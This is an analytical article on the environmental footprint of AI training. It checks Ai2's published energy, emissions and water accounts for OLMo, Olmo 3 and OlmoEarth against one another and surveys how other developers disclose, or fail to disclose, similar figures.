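This kind of training divides the GPUs into two groups. The generators run the current model to produce attempted answers, called rollouts, one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. The trainers then adjust the model to make successful rollouts more likely. Reasoning models produce long rollouts. Olmo 3's averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. The trainers can't start until the rollouts arrive, and they were idle about three quarters of the time.

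The generator accounted for 87% of the Think model's post-training energy. Reinforcement learning used 23 times as much energy for Think as for Instruct because it processed 33 times as many tokens, about 18.7 billion compared with 564 million. Think therefore used less energy per token. Both models still used much more energy per token than in pretraining, where the GPUs can process a whole passage in parallel. Each token that Think trained on during reinforcement learning took about 22 times as much energy as a pretraining token.

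Morrison and colleagues did not log the generator's energy in the same way as pretraining's. The published figure matches, to the kilowatt-hour, 68,500 GPU-hours at a flat 600 watts, a wattage they describe as an estimate. An error in that estimate would affect both twins, so it shouldn't change the ratio much. The twins' GPU-hours alone differ by a factor of 13.5.

The ratio does depend on where the count begins. Before they diverge, both 32-billion-parameter models go through the same fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, which used 24,864 kWh. If that stage counts towards both, the ratio falls from 17 to 4. If pretraining counts too, the final runs for the Think model took only 6% more energy than those for the Instruct model.

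That may understate its effect, because experiments with reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as the final runs. Long answers also use more energy every time someone runs the model. The replies in the 2025 simulation averaged around 200 tokens, so its break-even points are of little use for judging a model that writes thousands of tokens per reply.

The extra computation for reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, compared with the models after preference optimisation.

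### The same accounting for satellite images

Ai2 has also applied the method to OlmoEarth, a family of models that interpret satellite images. In *OlmoEarth*, Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) sampled GPU power about every 25 milliseconds and reported 4,307 kWh of energy, 1.72 tonnes of carbon emissions and 6.67 kL of water for pretraining and fine-tuning. The largest model has 300 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model.

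The follow-up, *OlmoEarth v1.2* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), revises a May report on version 1.1 and describes a way to represent each satellite image with a third as many tokens. It is a good example of Green AI in the 2019 sense, since its main result is about the same accuracy with less computation. Pretraining the Base model took 34% of the original's GPU-hours and 39% of its energy, and the average score on one set of tests stayed at 65.2. Of the two smallest models, one used 2% less energy than before and the other used 10% more.

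The Base model's emissions fell to 44% of the original's, a smaller drop than in its energy use. The published totals for the new models imply a carbon intensity of about 0.38 kg per kilowatt-hour, up from 0.332 in 2025. This increase has nothing to do with the models themselves, which is a reason to publish energy use alongside emissions.

### Checking the accounts against one another

The table compares the five accounts. Energy includes data-centre overheads in every row, but only the Olmo 3 row includes the rest of the computing equipment.

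| Account | Scope | Energy | CO2 equivalent | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groeneveld and colleagues, 2024 | Two OLMo pretraining runs | 263 MWh | 70 t | not counted |
| Morrison and colleagues, 2025 | Final runs, development, GPU manufacture | 1,372 MWh | 493 t | 2,769 kL |
| Herzog and colleagues, 2025 | OlmoEarth pretraining and fine-tuning | 5.2 MWh | 1.72 t | 6.67 kL |
| Morrison and colleagues, 2026 | Whole Olmo 3 pipeline, GPU manufacture | 12,300 MWh | 4,251 t | 15,887 kL |
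| Tseng and colleagues, 2026 | OlmoEarth v1.2 pretraining | 1.2 MWh | 0.46 t | 1.56 kL |

The 2026 paper reports a carbon total roughly eight times the one from 2025. Part of the increase comes from the new factor of 1.74, which is an estimate from the research group Epoch AI rather than a measurement of Ai2's servers. Applying it to the 2025 account would raise 493 tonnes to about 840, making the growth about fivefold. The factor is probably the least certain number in the calculation. It implies that GPUs draw 57% of the computing equipment's power, while Dodge and colleagues measured 74% in a single server, though the factor also covers equipment outside the server.

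The 2025 paper's abstract puts development emissions at about 50% of training emissions, or 159 tonnes against 312. Development was therefore 34% of the combined emissions, and it took about 41% of the combined GPU-hours. The 2026 paper restates the earlier figure as about 50% of total compute and reports a rise from there to 82.2%. The rise is larger when both years are measured in GPU-hours, because the share doubled from about 41% to 82.2%.

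Some of the rise may come from how the runs were classified. The final runs in the 2025 account include six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development would raise development's share of emissions from 34% to 40%.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages in the pipeline, each of which needs its own experiments. Their figures give this only limited support. Development took 79% of the GPU-hours in pretraining and mid-training alone, and including all of post-training raises its share by less than three percentage points. Most of the increase must come from more experimentation in stages that OLMo 2 also had, above all with data mixtures. Estimates based on the finances of three AI companies also put development's share high, at 77 to 90% of research spending on computation.

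Ai2 generated training data for Olmo 3 on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. The account puts the emissions from this at 675 tonnes, 16% of the total, which is exactly the result of applying the Texas cluster's overheads and carbon intensity to 4.87 million hours at 200 watts. The water figure also uses the Texas factors. The 2024 account showed a twentyfold difference between two grids, so the 675 tonnes are best treated as a placeholder until someone recalculates them for Tennessee.

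The 172-tonne estimate for manufacturing the hardware has a related problem. It counts the two processors in each of Frontier's AMD chips as separate GPUs and assigns each one the same footprint as a complete H100. This has little effect on the total. In May 2026 the paper still described such estimates as rough and said that GPU manufacturers did not disclose the data needed to improve them.

The 2025 table lists 230 MWh and 101 tonnes of emissions for OLMo 2 13B, but these figures are inconsistent. At Iowa's carbon intensity, 101 tonnes corresponds to about 288 MWh, which also matches the water figure. The two energy figures differ by a factor of 1.25, almost exactly the square of the Iowa data centre's PUE of 1.12. Someone may have divided by the PUE instead of multiplying by it, and the tonnage would then be right. Or 230 MWh may be the energy used at the GPUs, with the overhead then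 applied twice, and the run would have emitted about 90 tonnes. The emissions error is at most about 2% of the 493-tonne total, and readers can detect it only because Ai2 published the energy, carbon and water figures and the factors that connect them.

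## Who took up the practice, and who disputes its value

Few developers besides Ai2 publish figures detailed enough for readers to check, and the share disclosing anything has fallen since 2022. Many research papers now report computation, but almost none report emissions.

### Research papers

McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used a language model to read all 5,285 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported the computational cost of their methods in some form, and about 1% mentioned environmental effects. To choose the model, they tested eight on 200 papers and took the smallest of the five that agreed with one another at least 90% of the time. The 1% figure is rough, because models that agree can still share a mistake and 1% is only about 50 papers, but the gap between the two figures is far too large for such errors to explain.

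Schwartz and colleagues can't be credited with the whole 40%, because authors also state their hardware and running times so that others can repeat the work, and nobody has made the same count for earlier years. Researchers are still asking conferences to adopt emissions reporting. McGinness and colleagues want every submission to state the carbon dioxide its experiments emitted. In *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) propose that conferences encourage reporting through their checklists and expect less of small projects.

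McGinness and colleagues also turn the 2019 paper's complaint about small, expensive gains into a rule for choosing a model. A model is acceptable if its score A is close enough to the best score:

A(best) − A ≤ √(ΔA(best)² + ΔA²)

ΔA is the uncertainty in a score. The rule picks the acceptable model that uses the fewest resources. If the best model scores 90% and a smaller one 87.5%, each with an uncertainty of 2 points, the tolerance is 2.8 points and the rule picks the smaller model. A larger test that cut both uncertainties to 1 point would reduce the tolerance to 1.4 points, which would rule the smaller model out. The rule therefore favours small models most when the testing is poor.

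The term "Green AI" now covers more than it did in 2019. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in *Green AI: A systematic review and meta-analysis*, drew on 103 studies and defined it to include energy, carbon, water and the materials in hardware, from manufacture to disposal. Under that definition, a project can become greener by moving to a cleaner grid without performing fewer operations. The number of studies in their review rises from 6 for 2019 to 24 for 2024, but their search terms leaned towards industry and manufacturing, so these counts don't cover the whole field.

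Citations of Ai2's work are easier to document than adoption of its methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, cites the 2019 paper as a source for its indicators. Raza and colleagues cite the 2022 cloud study to support their assumption that GPUs draw 60 to 80% of their rated power. Ai2 has also drawn on the work of others, including the BLOOM study, from which it took a manufacturing estimate.

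### What other developers disclose

The table compares what Ai2's account of OLMo 2 covers with what four other developers' reports cover. It relies largely on two reviews of earlier reporting, one by Morrison and colleagues and the other in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026).

| Report | Final runs | Development | Water | Making the hardware | Use |
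|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Meta's Llama | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Google's Gemma | one total for pretraining | no | no | no | no |
| Mistral's life-cycle assessment | yes | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| Ai2's OLMo 2 | yes | yes | yes | GPUs only | simulated |

The two reviews disagree about BLOOM. Morrison and colleagues group its report with those limited to the final training run, but López-Rauhut and colleagues describe a breakdown by model size and activity that includes evaluation, so "partly" seems fair. The French company Mistral assessed two of its models. Its report has the widest scope of the four, but it's unclear whether that includes research and development.

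Most released models come with no emissions figures. Hugging Face added an emissions field to its model pages in 2022, but *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 0.2% of repositories use it. Many of the site's more than two million models are copies or format conversions that involved no new training, so the rate may be higher among newly trained models.

Wang and colleagues estimated the missing emissions for the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. When a developer gave no energy figure, they estimated electricity use from the number of operations, then converted it to carbon. The total came to about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, nearly a fifth of that total, so a few large model families probably account for much of it. Schwartz and colleagues proposed counting operations to compare methods, and outsiders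 now also use the count to estimate emissions when they have no meter readings.

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 and found that the share whose developers published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply. They also looked at the 20 models used most in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They found that 2% of the tokens went through a model with published figures, and 84% went through models whose developers had released too little information for anyone to make an estimate.

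*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. Mistral is also among the ten, presumably because the index scores each company's flagship model and Mistral's life-cycle assessment covered other models.

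AI21 Labs is also on the list, though a year earlier it had given figures of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The top of the energy range is a third higher than the bottom, while the top of the carbon range is 150 times the bottom. Nearly all the uncertainty must therefore have been about the electricity supply, the problem Dodge and colleagues studied in 2022.

### Closed laboratories and the law

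OpenAI and Anthropic had not published figures for their greenhouse gas emissions by August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts and training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Without a parameter count, outsiders have to guess at the energy behind an answer. A common approximation for the operations a language model needs is:

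operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

A model's active parameters are those it uses for each token. For leading closed models, McGinness and colleagues suggest assuming 50 billion, about the number in an open model with similar test scores. If the true number were 200 billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of four.

The large cloud companies publish company-wide environmental reports, but these are hard to compare. According to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), Amazon doesn't say how much electricity it uses, and Google gives no company-wide figure for water efficiency. Only Meta reports the water that power plants consume to generate its electricity. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times what Meta's data centres used directly. All the operational water in Ai2's OLMo accounts is indirect, so Ai2 would have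 reported zero operational water if it had followed the other companies' practice. Peter Gleick, who co-founded a water research institute, told Axios that holding companies responsible for this indirect use was probably not entirely fair, but that the question was legitimate and could push them towards power sources that need less water.

Raza and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption. But developers can document a figure without publishing it, and in July 2026 Axios found no law that required companies to detail many of AI's environmental effects.

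A California law, SB 253, comes closer. From November 2026 it requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, which come from their own operations and the energy they buy. Raimonde and Maxwell think OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to classify most of their emissions as Scope 3, which covers the supply chain, because they rent computing from other companies. Scope 3 reports aren't due until 2027, and the deadline could slip. Nobody could work out the emissions from training a particular model even from a complete report, because it would give only company-wide totals.

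### Other evidence on development compute

Two sources outside Ai2 are relevant to its finding that development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. In the more detailed one, López-Rauhut and colleagues studied Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations. Kyutai, a privately funded French laboratory, built Moshi over nine months and gave the researchers its logs of 3,534 training runs.

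Final training took less than 4% of the computation in those logs. Design and hyperparameter tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and safety analyses and ablations (experiments that remove or change one component to see whether it matters) another 11%. Nearly 89% of the computation went to 13% of the runs. Judging by the paper's percentages, the logs cover roughly three million GPU-hours.

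Those logs exclude Helium, the ordinary language model from which Kyutai built Moshi, but Kyutai supplied Helium's totals separately. Developing Helium took about 6.5 times as much computation as its final training run, compared with about 40 times for Moshi's main model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to Moshi being arguably the first model of its kind, while Helium followed a familiar design.

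A ratio of 6.5 means development took about 85% of Helium's computation, close to Ai2's 82%. That counts against Ai2's view that a pipeline with many stages explains its high share, because Kyutai trained Helium in a single stage. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against generalising from one project, and their warning applies to this comparison too.

In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) drew on company finances. They estimated the operations used to train each released model, converted these to GPU-hours and then to dollars, and divided the total by the company's spending on computing for research. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars. For example, leaving MiniMax's video models out of its final runs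 lowers its share to 12.2%.

Denain and Wu count the generation of training data as research, but Ai2's 82% leaves it out. Adding Ai2's estimate for data generation would put final runs at about 16% of its operational emissions, still within Epoch AI's range. These results make it likely that final runs are a minority of the work at quite different organisations. They don't show whether development's share has grown, because none of the three companies has an earlier figure.

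Morrison and colleagues also misread a caveat in the Epoch AI estimate. They write that development's share would be even larger if measured in operations, because experiments use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do. Denain and Wu correctly conclude the opposite, because a GPU that spends part of an hour waiting performs fewer operations in that hour. Measured in operations, as Schwartz and colleagues proposed in 2019, development's share would probably be below 82%.

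### Dividing by the number of users

Some critics accept the totals but think they are misleading. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Masley compares training a model to manufacturing a product, and argues that the emissions of either should be judged by how many people use it. He divides a high estimate for GPT-4, 15,000 tonnes, by 100 to 200 million weekly users and gets 75 to 150 grams per user, a little less than the emissions from making one compact disc.

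Including development and hardware makes little difference. Masley doubles his figure to allow for them, following the BLOOM study. A harsher test is to assume that the 15,000 tonnes cover only the final training run and multiply by 5.6, the ratio of total GPU-hours to final-run GPU-hours for Olmo 3. That gives 84,000 tonnes, or 420 to 840 grams per user, which is still small compared with most people's yearly emissions.

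The argument is weaker for models with fewer users. Masley gets about 171 grams per user for xAI's Grok 4, but only by dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000 tonnes by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Olmo 3 would need 28 to 57 million users to match the GPT-4 figure. Ai2 also built it partly for other researchers to study, and the number of users doesn't measure that benefit.

A per-user figure helps someone decide whether to use a chatbot, but a grid planner needs the total. Masley concedes that all AI training together may come to use whole percentage points of American electricity. His method also depends on data that companies have stopped disclosing. The estimates he cites for GPT-4 range from 5,184 to 14,994 tonnes, largely because they are based on different assumptions about its electricity.

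### Efficiency and total use

Another dispute concerns what developers do with the savings. If a new chip halves the energy per operation and a developer responds by training with three times as many operations, energy use rises by half. Economists call the lost saving a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total use ends up higher than before, as it does here.

In the title of a 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues at Google predicted that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink". They pointed to the stable share of Google's energy that went to machine learning. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, reply that Google's total energy use was growing, so a stable share meant that machine learning was using more energy.

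Morand and colleagues estimated the footprints of 234 models in Epoch AI's database. For 131 of them they multiplied the training time by the number of graphics cards. For the rest they used:

GPU-hours = training operations ÷ (the card's peak operations per hour × 0.27)

The factor of 0.27 allows for the gap between a card's peak speed and its speed in practice. They found that energy use and emissions per model had grown exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though the cards had become much more efficient. The footprints still grew in a simulation where electricity became 25% cleaner every year from 2019, which would cut carbon intensity by 82% by 2025.

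Some individual estimates are poor. The one for BLOOM is 220 tonnes, while the published figures they cite are 50 to 80. But errors of that size can't produce an exponential trend over twelve years, so the plateau had not arrived for these models by 2025. Whether efficiency caused the growth is less clear. Models trained on more efficient cards used more energy, but those models are also newer, and companies had other reasons to spend more on training. Raza and colleagues, who share the concern about rebound, acknowledge that nobody has firmly established the causal link.

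Efficient chips can also move emissions from the data centre to the factory, because newer cards take more energy and material to make. Morand and colleagues' calculation for GPT-4 implies 0.058 kg of manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour, more than four times the 0.013 kg in Ai2's accounts. Across their sample, manufacturing averaged 23% of the carbon footprint, compared with 4% for Olmo 3. Ai2's manufacturing figure may therefore be much too low.

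### Models derived from open releases

Raza and colleagues object that a report on a single model leaves out the models other people build from it. Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it, compress it or merge it with another, but hardly anyone reports the energy this takes. The researchers propose a standard record of hardware, running time, carbon emissions, water use and parent model. Software would fill in each record automatically, and public dashboards would show the totals.

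The paper's main example doesn't support its claim about scale. The paper cites 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3, each taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and puts the total at between half and three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But even at 500 hours each, 146 derivatives come to 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 hours each. There may be that many undocumented derivatives, but the paper doesn't show that there are.

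They also consider the objections that reporting would burden small teams and that developers would understate their emissions. They reply that the scheme is voluntary and accepts rough estimates, which would still reveal trends. Hugging Face's emissions field is a bad sign for this plan, since it is also voluntary and almost nobody fills it in.

Ai2 argues, by contrast, that openness saves others from repeating its work. The final training runs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took 246,513 GPU-hours, about as many as 490 fine-tunes would take at the top of the range that Raza and colleagues give. On those figures, releasing the model saves computation if more than about one in 490 of the people who fine-tune it would otherwise have trained a similar model from scratch.
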